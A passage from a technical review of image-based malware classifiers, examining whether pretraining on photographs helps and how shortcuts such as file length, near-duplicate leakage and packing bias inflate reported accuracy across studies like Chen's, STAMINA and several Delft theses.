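Only one of Chen's comparisons includes a convolutional network without pretraining. On Malimg, the small Inception network trained from scratch scored 95.28%, 4.0 percentage points below the pretrained network. But the two networks also differed in size, and the pretrained network's input images had 64 times as many pixels. Chen acknowledges that the smaller network may have done worse because resizing had removed information from its images.

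The conventional classifiers give a rough idea of how much picture size could matter, because they have no pretraining at either size. XGBoost scored higher on the larger pictures by 3.1 percentage points on Malimg, 5.9 on the Microsoft dataset and 3.2 in the detection experiment. The pretrained network led the small Inception by 4.0, 3.6 and 1.3 points respectively. If a convolutional network gains as much from larger pictures as XGBoost did, picture size alone would account for most of the lead on Malimg and all of it on the other two datasets.

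This is only a rough estimate, because XGBoost received principal components in one case and raw pixels in the other, and a convolutional network may use extra detail differently. Still, the results don't support the claim that pretraining improved accuracy by four points or any other specific amount.

The comparison with XGBoost on the larger pictures avoids the problem of picture size, but the two models differ in more than pretraining. Inception is a convolutional network designed for images, while XGBoost worked from a short summary of the pixels. The convolutional design might have helped even without pretraining on photographs. Chen did not train the full Inception from random weights on the larger pictures, so the results do not separate the effect of the design from that of pretraining.

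Chen's preliminary experiment suggests that frozen features learned from photographs miss something useful for classifying malware. Combining the transferred network with one trained from scratch reduced the false positive rate by a factor of 4.2 and raised accuracy by 0.3%, so the two networks must have made partly different mistakes.

### The 0.75% false positive rate may be missed malware

In the detection experiment, Chen reports an accuracy of 99.67%, a true positive rate of 99.94% and a false positive rate of 0.750%. These three numbers determine how much of the test set belonged to the "positive" class, which in malware detection normally means the malicious files. If π is that share, then

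$$\text{accuracy}=\pi\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)(1-\text{FPR}),$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Solving for π gives

$$\pi=\frac{\text{accuracy}-(1-\text{FPR})}{\text{TPR}-(1-\text{FPR})}=\frac{0.9967-0.9925}{0.9994-0.9925}\approx 0.61 .$$

But only 39% of the files in the dataset were malicious, and 60.8% were benign. Rounding is unlikely to explain the mismatch. The same calculation gives 60.8% for the weak naive Bayes classifier, where rounding matters less because the two rates are much further apart. It also gives 60.8% for a shallow neural network that labelled nearly every file positive.

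The F<sub>1</sub> score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, gives another check. If 60.8% of the files are in the positive class, Chen's rates give an F<sub>1</sub> of 99.73%, which is the reported value. If 39.2% are, F<sub>1</sub> would be 99.39% and the accuracy would be 99.52% instead of 99.67%.

There are two likely explanations. Chen's software may have treated "benign" as the positive class, in which case the network missed 0.75% of the malware and its false alarm rate was only 0.06%. Alternatively, the paper may have swapped the two file counts, and there were 16,518 malicious files and 10,639 benign ones. In that case, 0.75% is the false alarm rate. Both explanations are inferred from the published numbers, because the paper does not say which class is positive.

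Chen also reports that the false positive rate can be reduced to zero at an accuracy of 98.03%. If the file counts are wrong, the detector raises no false alarms on the test set and misses about 3% of the malware. If the labels are reversed, it catches all the malware but wrongly flags about 3% of benign files, above the 0.1% to 1% that most careful researchers aim for.

Under either explanation, the headline result depends on very few files. An accuracy of 99.67% on about 2,716 test files means nine errors. Eight would be in the smaller class and one in the larger, where a single file makes the difference between 99.94% and 100%.

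### STAMINA tested the method on newer files

In 2020, Intel and Microsoft applied Chen's method to a much larger dataset under the name STAMINA (static malware-as-image network analysis). Microsoft supplied hashes (short file identifiers) for 2.2 million Windows programs. The researchers again retrained the last part of a pretrained Inception-V1.

Chen had split files at random, so training and test files came from the same period. For STAMINA, the researchers instead ordered the files by the date each was first seen, and used 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. This is closer to how people use a detector, since it has to judge files that appear after its training ends.

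STAMINA's accuracy was 99.07% at a false positive rate of 2.58%. Paganini (2020), in *STAMINA, a new approach to malware detection by Microsoft, Intel*, also quotes a precision of 99.09% and a recall of 99.66% from the researchers' white paper. These figures are consistent, since the formula above and the same calculation from precision both give a test set that was about 74% malicious. According to Paganini, the researchers also measured recall at false positive rates from 0.1% to 10% because malware analysts had asked for it. Those results, which include the 87.05% recall at 0.1%, are more useful.

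STAMINA was less accurate on large files, according to Contentree's *STAMINA*, an online library's summary of the white paper. The summary reports 95.97% accuracy for large files and 99.07% for small ones, whereas Microsoft presents 99.07% as the overall result. If the summary is right, the error rate was more than four times as high on large files (4.03% against 0.93%). The system sorted files by size and segmented the large ones, which presumably means it divided them into pieces.

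According to the white paper, as quoted in E-Commerce Times' *Microsoft, Intel Combine Deep Learning and Pixels to Nix Malware*, the problem was that the researchers' software could not convert billions of pixels into JPEG images and then resize them. They found that methods based on metadata (information about a file rather than its full contents) had the advantage for such large files. Even with better software, each pixel in the resized image of a billion-byte file would represent about 20,000 bytes.

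It is also unclear how many files the researchers turned into images. Abouelkhaire and colleagues list STAMINA's dataset as 782,224 images, far fewer than 2.2 million. STAMINA may have used only part of the collection.

STAMINA is better evidence than Chen's experiments that a pretrained network can detect malware it has not seen before, because its dataset is larger and split by date. However, it is weak evidence of how much pretraining helps, because Microsoft gives no score for the same network trained from random weights. According to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft, Intel Introduce ‘STAMINA’ Approach to Malware Detection*, the researchers, like Chen, cited a shortage of data as a reason for pretraining. That argument is weaker here than it was for Malimg, because even 782,224 images is more than half the number in the standard ImageNet training set.

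### A simple method sometimes did better

In *Transfer Learning for Image-Based Malware Classification*, Bhodia, Prajapati and colleagues (2019) asked whether the image method was better than a much simpler one. They used ResNet34, a 34-layer network pretrained on ImageNet, and first confirmed that it worked on Malimg. (They count 9,339 images in Malimg, not 9,458. Chen's 7,481 training images are 80% of the smaller number, so Chen probably used the same version.) After they added 3,304 benign Windows files, the network's accuracy was 98.39% for detecting malware and 94.80% for classifying files as benign or as one of the 25 malware families.

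Malimg consists of images, and the researchers did not have the original programs, so they used Malicia for the comparison. Malicia is a collection of Windows malware with 9,895 usable files in 51 families. Four families had more than 100 files each and made up 95% of the total.

The simpler method was *k*-nearest neighbours, which Nataraj and colleagues had used on texture descriptors. Here *k* was 1, so each file got the label of the closest training file. The program compared files by 54 numbers, such as the size of the code, the number of imported functions and the average entropy of the sections. This method needs almost no training and doesn't use a neural network or images.

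| Test | Pretrained ResNet34 on images | Nearest neighbour on 54 features |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, four large families | 97.61% | 99.60% |
| Naming the family, or "benign" | 92.93% | 99.43% |
| Detection, families absent from training | 91.17% | 89.00% |

On families that both methods had seen in training, the nearest-neighbour method was clearly more accurate, making about one error for every twelve made by the network in the family test. These files probably had close relatives in the training data, which is the easiest case for a method that copies the label of the most similar file.

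The third test simulated new malware. Bhodia and colleagues trained on the four large families and the Windows files, then tested on the 452 files from the small families and 704 benign programs from Cygwin, a set of Unix-style tools for Windows. They used the Cygwin programs to check for false positives on unfamiliar benign software. The network detected 79% of the new malware and wrongly flagged 1% of the benign files. Its accuracy was 2.2 percentage points higher than the nearest-neighbour method's, a difference of about 25 files out of 1,156.

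The researchers conclude that image-based networks generalise somewhat better, but the test is small and uses only one set of new families. Missing 21% of the malware is also much worse than the results on known families, so both methods are weaker on new ones.

The study cannot show which part of the system made the difference, because the two systems had different inputs as well as different classifiers, and it did not test a ResNet34 with random starting weights. The header features may also contain shortcuts. The paper mentions no rescaling of the 54 numbers, and without it, straight-line distance depends almost entirely on the largest ones. In the paper's example file, the size of the loaded program is 413,696 and the required version of Windows is 5, so a nearest-neighbour search on unscaled numbers would match files mainly by size.

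### Comparisons with and without pretraining

Two members of the same group, Prajapati and Stamp (2021), later ran a broader comparison in *An Empirical Analysis of Image-Based Learning Techniques for Malware Classification*. They trained many types of network on 26,413 images from 20 families. Two pretrained networks were the most accurate, VGG-19 at 92.16% and ResNet152 at 91.50%. The best image network without pretraining reached 89.55%.

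The difference in picture size was the reverse of Chen's. The network without pretraining did best with pictures of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, while the pretrained networks used pictures of 224 by 224, so larger pictures cannot explain the pretrained networks' advantage of 2.6 points. But the network without pretraining had only two convolutional layers, and because training on the large pictures required so much computation, the researchers stopped after 8 epochs instead of the 50 they used for smaller ones. The pretrained networks had far more layers and 20 epochs of training, so pretraining, depth and training time could each have contributed to the advantage.

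The April 2026 study by Abouelkhaire and colleagues, on Android byteplots of 43 types, comes closest to a clean test of pretraining. They used the same ResNet18 design in every run and changed one or more components between runs. Their main measure was macro-F<sub>1</sub>, the plain average of the F<sub>1</sub> scores for the 43 types, so a rare type counts as much as a common one. In two pairs of runs, the listed settings differ only in the starting weights.

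| Shared settings | Random weights | ImageNet weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey pictures, no augmentation | 0.6535 | 0.6656 | +0.0121 |
| Coloured pictures, feature pyramid, Mixup and TrivialAugment | 0.6755 | 0.6927 | +0.0172 |

Pretraining raised the score in both pairs by one to two points out of 100. Nearly all of the gain came from recall (the share of each type's files that were labeled correctly, averaged across types), which rose by 2.1 and 2.5 points. Precision (the share of assigned labels that were correct) rose by less than 0.3 points.

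Even these small gains from pretraining are uncertain. Three runs with random weights, which appear to have the same settings as the first row of the table, scored 0.6317, 0.6449 and 0.6535. That spread of 0.022 is larger than either gain. The runs may have differed in learning rate or another optimiser setting, since the study searched over both and the results table omits them. Two pretrained runs with matching settings also differed by 0.022, and the worse of them, at 0.6315, scored below several runs without pretraining.

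Abouelkhaire and colleagues used one fixed data split and did not report repeated runs with error bars. Their results are consistent with a real gain of a point or two, or a smaller one. In the first pair, the network with random weights was the best of the three similar runs, so the pretrained network's lead there is less likely to be due to chance.

Augmenting the training images had a larger benefit. Adding Mixup and TrivialAugment to a pretrained network with the feature pyramid raised macro-F<sub>1</sub> from 0.6654 to 0.6927. A network trained from scratch with these augmentations (0.6755) also beat a pretrained network without them (0.6656), although the network trained from scratch also used coloured images and a feature pyramid. Researchers who compare a pretrained network that has these additions with a plain one trained from scratch could therefore credit pretraining with gains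 that have other causes.

Lokhande, Di Troia and colleagues (2026), in *Image-Based Techniques and Ensemble Soft Voting for Malware Classification*, tested frozen layers on a harder dataset of 17 Windows malware families with 1,000 files each. They converted each file into eight types of image. From these images, they extracted features with frozen networks that had ImageNet weights (VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer), with a convolutional network they had trained on the malware images, and with hand-designed descriptors, including one first developed for finding pedestrians in photographs. They then trained the same kinds of conventional classifier on each set of features.

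The best accuracy with frozen pretrained features was 73.8%, compared with 74.8% for the network trained on malware and 77.8% for the hand-designed descriptors. The one-point difference between the two kinds of network amounts to 17 of the 1,700 test files and could be due to chance. The hand-designed descriptors had a larger lead, classifying 68 more files correctly than the best pretrained features. Averaging the predictions of fifteen models from all three groups raised accuracy to 80.2%, so the different features captured some information that the others missed.

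This test used frozen features, and pretraining may help more when the network is fine-tuned. Lokhande and colleagues cite earlier research showing that a network's first layers learn general patterns and its last layers become specific to the original task. They took their features from just before the final layer, where they are most specific to photographs. Chen did the same and still reached 99.25% on Malimg, so frozen features may be a disadvantage only on harder data.

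The evidence for faster training is more consistent. Vhito, Suaboot and colleagues (2026), in *FDM*, found that transfer learning cut training time on malware images by an average factor of 2.14, with no significant loss of accuracy. This agrees with Farhat and Rammouz's earlier finding that a pretrained network needed at most a third as many epochs. Faster training could be a good reason for a company that retrains its detector often to use pretraining, even if the final accuracy is the same.

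### Scores vary more between datasets than between methods

The gains from pretraining are much smaller than the differences between datasets. One study reviewed by Vhito and colleagues used two image networks to extract features and applied the same method to four collections of malware images, with accuracy ranging from 85.79% to 99.14%. Abouelkhaire and colleagues report that standard networks had a macro-F<sub>1</sub> of only 0.47 to 0.48 on the full MalNet collection, which has 47 types of Android malware.

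Malimg is one of the easiest datasets. Two variants of one worm, Allaple, make up 49% of its images, so a classifier can get high accuracy by recognising those two and a few other large families. But Chen's average true positive rate was still 98.15% when every family counted equally, so the small families must be easy to recognise too. One reason may be that some family labels follow the images' appearance, as with the three Lolyda groups. Another may be that near-identical files ended up in both the training and test sets.

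Chen's random forest classified 95.53% of Malimg files correctly using only a 784-pixel greyscale image of each file, with no pretraining or convolutional layers. Each pixel represents about 190 bytes of a 150,000-byte file, which is far too coarse to show individual instructions. Overall layout and brightness are therefore enough to tell apart most families in this dataset.

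## How file length can drive the prediction

File length is one of the simplest properties a classifier could use instead of the code. Variants of one program are often about the same length, while unrelated programs often differ. Length still affects how a byteplot looks after resizing, even though every resized image is 224 by 224 pixels.

### How length survives resizing

Under the width table, a 50 KB file (at 1,024 bytes per KB) becomes a picture 128 pixels wide and 400 high, and a 400 KB file becomes one 512 wide and 800 high. Resizing stretches the smaller picture to 1.75 times its width and squeezes it to 56% of its height. It shrinks the larger picture to 44% of its width and 28% of its height. The same content therefore looks different in the two pictures.

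| | 50 KB file | 400 KB file |
|---|---|---|
| Picture before resizing | 128 × 400 | 512 × 800 |
| Bytes per pixel after resizing | about 1 | about 8 |
| Width of a 32-byte record after resizing | 56 pixels | 14 pixels |
| Share of the picture filled by a 4 KB block | 8% | 1% |

Suppose both files contain a data table of 32-byte records, which appears as vertical stripes. The stripes repeat every 56 pixels in one picture and every 14 in the other, so a kernel that responds strongly to one spacing may not respond to the other. Compressed data can also look smoother in the larger file's picture if the resizing software averages all the bytes that fall within a pixel. Random bytes typically differ from their mean by about 74 brightness levels, but averages of eight bytes differ by only about 26.

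At the edge of a width band, a small change in file length changes the image a lot. A 60 KB file has 128 columns and 480 rows. A 61 KB file has 256 columns and 244 rows, so after resizing its patterns are half as wide and almost twice as tall. Within a band, only the vertical scale changes with length. Horizontal scale therefore indicates the band, and vertical scale gives a finer estimate of length within it.

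These numbers follow from the width table rather than from an experiment. They show that a resized byteplot contains information about file length, but they don't show that any network uses it.

Padding can also reveal file length. In Chen's method it reveals almost nothing, because the zeros fill less than one row, but other methods add many more zeros. In *Generative Adversarial Networks and Image-Based Malware Classification*, Nguyen, Di Troia and colleagues (2022) made some of their images from only the first 16,384 bytes of each file, arranged in a square of 128 by 128 pixels, and added zeros to shorter files. Zeros fill the last 37.5% of the square for a 10 KB file, while a file of 16 KB or more needs no padding.

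Without width bands, file length no longer causes sudden jumps, but it still has a gradual effect. *Deep learning at the shallow end* (2018) describes a method that rescales every file to a single line of 10,000 values, so each value represents about 5 bytes of a 50 KB file and about 41 bytes of a 400 KB file.

Chen removed benign files under 5 kB from the detection experiment but does not mention doing the same for malware. Chen's reasons for the removal are distortion and, later in the paper, the skewed distribution of file sizes. If the collection also contained malware under 5 kB, every remaining file of that size was malicious, and the network could have classified those files by length alone. If it contained none, the removal made the test harder by taking away an easy way to recognise benign files. Chen reports neither the file lengths in the two classes nor the accuracy of a classifier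 that uses only length, so the effect on the 99.67% accuracy is unknown.

### Size alone identified nearly every file in one collection

Cardeira's Delft thesis of June 2026 includes the missing comparison, although for networks without pretraining. The main dataset has 10,010 unpacked files in 14 classes of equal size, 12 malicious and two benign. Eight classes contain Windows programs and six contain Linux programs. Cardeira also had packed versions of some files, 520 to 997 for each of six packing methods. Two of the methods, Mangle and MPRESS, work only on Windows programs, so their tests include only the eight Windows classes.

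Cardeira trained a separate ResNet-18 for each of the four encodings (greyscale, colour, Markov and entropy) under each of the seven conditions, 28 combinations in all. The thesis uses five-fold cross-validation, which splits the files into five parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four. For comparison, Cardeira gave a random forest only the logarithm of each file's size in bytes.

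The table shows accuracy in per cent. The last column gives the share of files that have a near-duplicate in another fold.

| Condition | Size-only forest | Greyscale | Colour | Markov | Entropy | Near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpacked | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Mangle | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| XOR | 99.9 | 99.3 | 99.0 | 78.6 | 100.0 | 54.5 |
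| UPX | 98.3 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 97.9 | 99.9 | 56.9 |
| zlib | 95.0 | 49.6 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| ZIP | 94.0 | 54.3 | 54.5 | 56.2 | 99.8 | 0.0 |
| MPRESS | 52.5 | 96.5 | 93.3 | 37.1 | 99.6 | 0.0 |

(Cardeira draws no conclusions from the XOR files, because most of their structure was still visible after the supposed encryption.)

Using only file size, the forest scored 100% on the unpacked files, where guessing would score about 7%. It scored at least 94% under every packing method except MPRESS. A neural network's perfect score on the unpacked files is therefore not evidence that it recognised anything about the code.

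The forest's score shows that the length shortcut was available, but not that a network used it, since a network could reach the same accuracy in another way. The zlib and ZIP results suggest that the greyscale networks made poor use of length. Size alone was enough for 95% and 94% accuracy, but these networks scored only 49.6% and 54.3%. Even under UPX, the greyscale network was 11 points less accurate than the forest.

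One reason may be that the forest gets a much more precise measure of length than the network. A forest can separate two groups of files whose sizes differ by a few bytes. Adding 200 bytes to a 50 KB file lengthens its byteplot by less than two rows out of 400, or less than one row after resizing. The packed datasets were also small. A zlib fold left about 800 training files, or 57 per class, which may be enough for a forest with one input but too few for an 18-layer network trained from random weights. A pretrained network might have made better use of the same files.

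The MPRESS results are the clearest evidence that byteplot networks can use something other than length. MPRESS compressed most classes into nearly the same range of sizes, 25 to 29 KB, and only the Botnet class differed, at 95 to 96 KB. File size alone gave 52.5% accuracy, but the greyscale network reached 96.5% and the colour network 93.3%. Cardeira also trained a forest on summary statistics of each file's entropy. Adding file size raised its accuracy to 86.5%, still below both networks.

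Every network classified the Botnet files packed with MPRESS perfectly. Cardeira argues that the Markov network must have learned something genuine about them, because a Markov image has the same dimensions whatever the file's length. However, a longer file fills more of the image's cells. If the compressed bytes were random, a 27 KB file would fill about 34% of the cells and a 95.5 KB file about 78%. The Markov network scored only 37.1% overall in this test, so its success on the one class with a distinctive length is at least as consistent with a size shortcut as with genuine learning.

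File length could also help to explain the near-perfect entropy results under ZIP and zlib. These are otherwise hard to explain, because well-compressed data has high entropy throughout, whatever family it came from. With Cardeira's settings, a 10 KB file produces 625 entropy values and a 20 KB file produces 1,265. Resizing spreads each value over about 80 pixels in the first case and 40 in the second, so the picture shows roughly how long the file was. When Cardeira cropped the padded bottom edge and retrained the entropy networks, they kept at least 99% accuracy, so they did not need the padding, but cropping does not hide the picture's scale. This explanation is unproven, since greyscale pictures also show scale and the networks trained on them did badly on the same files.

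### Near-duplicates in training and test data

Cardeira's last column covers another shortcut, near-duplicate leakage, in which almost identical files end up in both the training and test data. A classifier can then label a test file correctly by matching it to the near-copy it saw in training, without learning anything that would help with a new variant.

Removing exact duplicates does not prevent this, and ordinary checksums cannot find near-duplicates. Cardeira used TLSH, a hash that gives similar files similar values, and counted two files as near-duplicates if their TLSH distance was at most 30. By that standard, every unpacked file had a near-duplicate in another fold, and therefore in the training data of the network that classified it. With a looser limit of 70, the share of files with a near-duplicate in another fold was 69.5% for UPX and below 5% for zlib and ZIP. For MPRESS it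 was zero under both limits.

Length and near-duplication are hard to separate in the unpacked files, because near-duplicates usually have almost the same length. Packing partly separates them. zlib and ZIP removed the near-duplicates but left length predictive of the class, and the greyscale networks' accuracy fell to about 50%. MPRESS also removed the near-duplicates and made length much less useful, but the greyscale network still reached 96.5%. Its accuracy therefore did not simply follow either shortcut. These comparisons are not controlled, because each packing method also changed nearly everything else in the image.

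The same problem probably affects older results. Cardeira cites research that found almost identical files within the families of Malimg and similar datasets. Chen split Malimg at random, which can put near-duplicates in both the training and test sets, so the 99.25% accuracy may partly reflect test files that closely resembled training files. Measuring this effect would require repeating the experiment with each group of near-duplicates kept on one side of the split. Cardeira measured the leakage but did not retrain the networks on such a split.

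Cardeira's dataset may exaggerate both shortcuts. Its files were generated for research, with their harmful functions disabled, and variants from one generator may resemble one another more closely than variants that criminals write over several years. The files' origin is confidential, and Cardeira did not know how the packed versions were made. All the networks started from random weights, so the results do not show what a network pretrained on photographs would have learned.

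### Pictures of eight by eight pixels were enough

*Why Does Aggressive Resizing Preserve Malware Image Classification Performance?* (Mitu, 2026), a companion thesis, tested how much of the picture a network needs by training ResNet-18 networks on greyscale pictures of 13 sizes, from 224 by 224 pixels down to a single pixel. The dataset again had 10,010 unpacked files in 14 classes, and the networks again started from random weights.

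Mitu compared nearest-neighbour resizing, which copies one original pixel for each new one, with bilinear and bicubic resizing, which blend several neighbouring pixels. Accuracy stayed above 99% for all three methods down to 8 by 8 pixels, where each pixel represents 800 bytes of a 50 KB file.

| Picture size | Nearest-neighbour | Bilinear | Bicubic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | above 99% | above 99% | above 99% |
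| 4 × 4 | 99.2% | 95.0% | 95.5% |
| 2 × 2 | 94.0% | 84.5% | 86.9% |
| 1 × 1 | 21.8% | 42.5% | 43.4% |

A network that reaches 94% accuracy from four pixels cannot be analysing a program's instructions. Mitu also trained decision trees, which classify by a series of yes-or-no comparisons, on the values that nearest-neighbour resizing kept. A tree reached 84.5% accuracy with four values and 51.8% with one.

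Near-duplicates could explain much of this. Two almost identical files of the same length have byteplots of the same dimensions, so nearest-neighbour resizing picks bytes from the same positions in both, and most of these bytes will match. Four bytes can then be enough to identify the group. Length also matters because the chosen positions shift if one variant is longer than another. Mitu used checksums to prevent copies of the same file from appearing in both the training and test data, but this would not have removed the near-duplicates that Cardeira found.

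Mitu traced the most informative pixels of the 4 by 4 pictures back to their places in the files. Several always or mostly fell within executable code, because such code often occupies the same relative position in a file and resizing happens to sample that position. As Mitu points out, this does not mean that a classifier understood the code.

The single-pixel pictures also show that a simple classifier's success is weak evidence of what a neural network uses. Given the same byte, the tree reached 51.8% accuracy and the network only 21.8%. The two results come from different splits of the data, but that is unlikely to explain a 30-point gap.

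In another test, Mitu removed fine detail from pictures by shrinking them and then enlarging them to their original size, and gave them to networks trained at 224 by 224 pixels. With nearest-neighbour resizing, accuracy stayed above 60% down to 64 by 64 pixels and fell to about 40% at 48 by 48. With the other two methods, it was close to guessing by 48 by 48. The full-size networks therefore depended on fine detail, even though other networks could do without it. File length could still explain this, because the scale of fine texture depends partly on length. Mitu leaves file size open as an explanation and recommends comparing such networks with classifiers that use only file size, byte counts or entropy.

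### Other Delft results suggest that length is not the whole explanation

Two more theses from the same group help show how far length could account for these scores. Rietveldt (2026), in *Classifying Packed Malware with Convolutional Neural Networks*, lists the median file size of each class. Six of the eight Windows classes have medians between 19 and 22 KB, and two Linux families, Mirai and Gafgyt, both have a median of 81 KB. Rietveldt's networks still separated all 14 classes perfectly when the files were unpacked, which they could hardly have done from rough length alone with so many classes of similar size.

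The overlap also makes Cardeira's perfect size-only score puzzling. Windows files usually grow in steps of 512 bytes, so those six classes have only seven possible lengths from 19 to 22 KB. The theses probably used different versions of the data. Cardeira describes all the files as at least 25 KB long, but several of Rietveldt's medians are below that, the lowest being 6 KB. Rietveldt also says that debug sections, which contain information for programmers, had been stripped from the files, a step Cardeira does not mention. The ZIP and zlib files differ as well. Rietveldt found that only their code sections were compressed, and the networks scored almost perfectly on them, whereas Cardeira's accuracies were about 50%.

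Tănăsescu (2026), in *Robustness of CNN-based malware byteplot classification under standard image transformations*, turned greyscale test pictures upside down. This leaves the file's length and the scale of its textures unchanged, but accuracy fell from almost 100% to 40%. Mirroring the pictures from left to right reduced it only to 96%. A network that relied on length alone should have been equally accurate after both changes. But the training data contained no upside-down pictures, so the networks may have used length together with the vertical arrangement of the file, and failed when the two no longer matched as they had in training.

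The four theses are not independent evidence. They came out of one student project in June 2026, which the repository record of Mitu's thesis lists as "How is it possible machines can learn from malware images?" The students had the same two supervisors, one of whom, Akash Amalan, supplied the data. All four trained ResNet-18 networks from random weights. An unusual flaw in the synthetic files could affect every result.

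### What is known about pretrained networks

Real malware files also differ greatly in length. Nguyen and colleagues used 26,412 Windows files from 20 families in a collection called MalExe. The average file size was 35 KB for Lolyda, 602 KB for Adload and 1,042 KB for Startpage. When they resized whole files to 128 by 128 pixels, each pixel represented about 2 bytes of an average Lolyda file and 65 bytes of an average Startpage file. The strength of the shortcut in this collection is unknown, because averages do not show how much the families overlap in size and the paper reports no accuracy for a classifier that uses only size.

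In the same paper, Nguyen and colleagues came closest to testing a pretrained network with file length mostly hidden. They trained a ResNet152 with ImageNet weights on pictures of only the first 16,384 bytes of each file, using a fixed set of colours for the byte values. They first trained a new layer with the rest frozen, then fine-tuned half of the pretrained layers. The network reached 91.39% accuracy on the 20 families, compared with 89.44% for XGBoost on the same pictures.

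For any file longer than 16,384 bytes, these pictures have no padding and the same scale, so neither padding nor scale can indicate the file's length. The network must have used other differences in the opening part of the file. Some information about size remained, because the header records the size of the code and of the loaded program, and files shorter than 16,384 bytes had padding. The paper doesn't give the same network's accuracy on resized pictures of whole files, so it is unclear whether the network would have used length if it had been easier to detect.

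No known study directly tests whether a pretrained network uses file length, though one may exist. Pretraining could make a network more or less sensitive to it. Filters learned from photographs respond to textures of particular sizes, which could help a network detect a change of scale. But photographs also show the same kind of object at many distances, so a network trained on them learns to ignore scale to some extent.

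### When length is legitimate evidence

As with publisher information, whether file length is a shortcut depends on what the classifier is for. An analyst sorting a backlog of samples from known families has good reason to use length. If one tool generated all the variants of a family, their similar lengths result from their common origin. A classifier that uses length can be useful for this sorting even without any information about what the programs do.

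Length is much weaker evidence that a program is malicious. Small utilities and large installers can both be harmless, and the relation between length and malice in a dataset may depend mostly on where the researchers found their benign files. Security tools that use file size often do so to save time. According to *High-resolution Image-based Malware Classification using Multiple Instance Learning* (2023), people who write rules for YARA, a tool that searches files for known patterns, commonly set a size limit, and YARA has its own limit of 64 MB.

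An attacker can lengthen a file with almost no effort by appending data to the overlay. According to the same paper, attackers already enlarge files to get past size limits, and MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods, lists the technique. Shortening a file is harder because the attacker has to remove something the program does not need, rewrite the program more compactly or pack it, and packing changes much more than length.

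If a detector associates short files with malware, an attacker can easily evade it just by adding bytes. A detector that associates long files with malware is harder to evade, but it will raise false alarms on large legitimate programs.

Appending data to a file changes more than its length. If an attacker adds 350 KB to a 50 KB program, the width of the picture changes from 128 to 512 pixels, and the original program occupies only the top eighth of the picture. The added bytes also have their own texture. If the prediction changes, the cause could be the length, the scale, the position of the original content or the appearance of the new bytes.

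### How to test whether a network uses length

A convincing test would start with a classifier trained on file size alone, using the same training and test split as the network. If this classifier does no better than guessing, length alone cannot explain the network's score. If it does well, the researchers must still check whether the network uses the same information. They should also round the file sizes to the precision that the resized picture preserves, because differences of a few bytes help the size-only classifier more than they could help the network.

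Next, the researchers would match the classes by size. They could divide the files into narrow ranges of length and keep the same number from every class in each range. A size-only classifier should then score no better than guessing. If a network trained on the original data loses much more accuracy on the matched test files than on a random sample of test files with the same number from each class, it probably relied on length. Training a second network on matched files would show how much it could learn without length. Matching leaves fewer training files, so a fair comparison needs a network trained on the same number of unmatched files.

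Matching files by length can only compare classes whose lengths overlap, and the files it keeps may be unusual for their family, such as the few very short Startpage files. Near-duplicates must also stay on the same side of the split, or the network may recognise copies even when length doesn't help it. If all the files in a family are near-duplicates, no split of that family can test whether the network recognises new variants.

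The last step is to change the apparent length without changing the content. One way is to draw the same bytes at a different width before resizing, so that a 50 KB file has the horizontal scale of a 400 KB one. Another is to append 1 KB to files near the edge of a width band and to files in the middle of one. Going from 60 to 61 KB changes the width, whereas going from 50 to 51 KB only adds eight rows. If predictions change much more often at the edge, the cause is the width rule rather than the extra kilobyte.

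Researchers could also shuffle large blocks of a file while keeping its length fixed. If the prediction stays the same, the network does not depend on the order of those blocks, although it could still be using their textures as well as the file's length. A stronger test would give a file from one family the length and picture dimensions typical of another. The network should predict the file's original family if it mainly uses content, and the other family if it mainly uses length.

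Chen's method allows a check that takes less computation, because its last layer receives only 1,024 numbers from the frozen network. Researchers could train a linear model to predict each file's length from those numbers. If the model failed, the last layer could probably make little use of length. If it succeeded, they could remove the part of the numbers that predicts length, retrain the last layer and measure how much accuracy drops. Some of the drop could come from removing genuine features that vary with length, so this check works best on classes already matched by length.

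## Packing and biased data collection as sources of shortcuts

Packing hides most of a program's original bytes, so a static classifier has to judge a packed file largely by what the packer added or left unchanged. This creates a shortcut whenever packing is more common in one class of the training data than in the other. According to *Beyond the Wrapper*, static classifiers often learn packing artefacts because packing is strongly associated with malice. Data collection can also create shortcuts, because benign and malicious programs usually come from different sources and often from different years.

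### How a classifier learns that packed means malicious

In a byteplot, compressed or encrypted data looks like even static, while ordinary code and data show visible bands. Suppose a laboratory collects 5,000 malicious files, 90% of them packed, and 5,000 benign files, 5% of them packed. The rule "packed means malicious" would classify 92.5% of this collection correctly. If 10,000 other files had the packing rates from the study of web downloads mentioned earlier, 58% for malware and 54% for benign software, the same rule would catch 58% of the malware but also flag 54% of the benign files.

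| Files | Packed, so flagged | Not packed, so passed | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, malicious | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
| Laboratory, benign | 250 | 4,750 | 95% |
| Downloads, malicious | 2,900 | 2,100 | 58% |
| Downloads, benign | 2,700 | 2,300 | 46% |

Accuracy falls from 92.5% to 52%, and more than half of the benign programs cause false alarms. The laboratory rates are invented, but any large gap in packing rates between the classes has a similar effect. A randomly chosen test set would not reveal the problem, because it has the same packing rates as the training set.

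Networks pretrained on photographs can detect packing very well. In *Packed Malware Detection Using Grayscale Binary-to-Image Representations*, Alkhateeb, Ghorbani and Habibi Lashkari (2025) froze two networks with ImageNet weights and trained new final layers to separate packed from unpacked Windows programs. They used 9,420 files of each kind, and about half of each kind were malicious. VGG16 averaged 96.5% accuracy and DenseNet121 averaged 96.2%, while a random forest given only 24 texture measurements per image reached 94.8%. A final layer trained to detect malware from such frozen features will therefore use packing if it correlates with the malware labels.

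Packing the same share of benign and malicious files does not remove the shortcut, because the two classes may use different packers. Alkhateeb and colleagues' collection shows this difference, although they did not use it to detect malware. Its packed malicious files use six packers, and its packed benign files use 26. UPX accounts for 870 malicious files and 123 benign ones, while 20 of the packers appear only on benign files. Guessing the more common class for each packer would be right for 77.5% of the packed files, compared with 51.9% for always guessing "benign".

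### What classifiers do with packed benign files

Aghakhani and colleagues tested both kinds of bias directly. They packed the programs in their collection with widely used free and commercial packers, which gave them 341,444 files whose packer they knew. They report results mainly for a random forest that used hand-built features instead of images, but say that MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes, behaved similarly.

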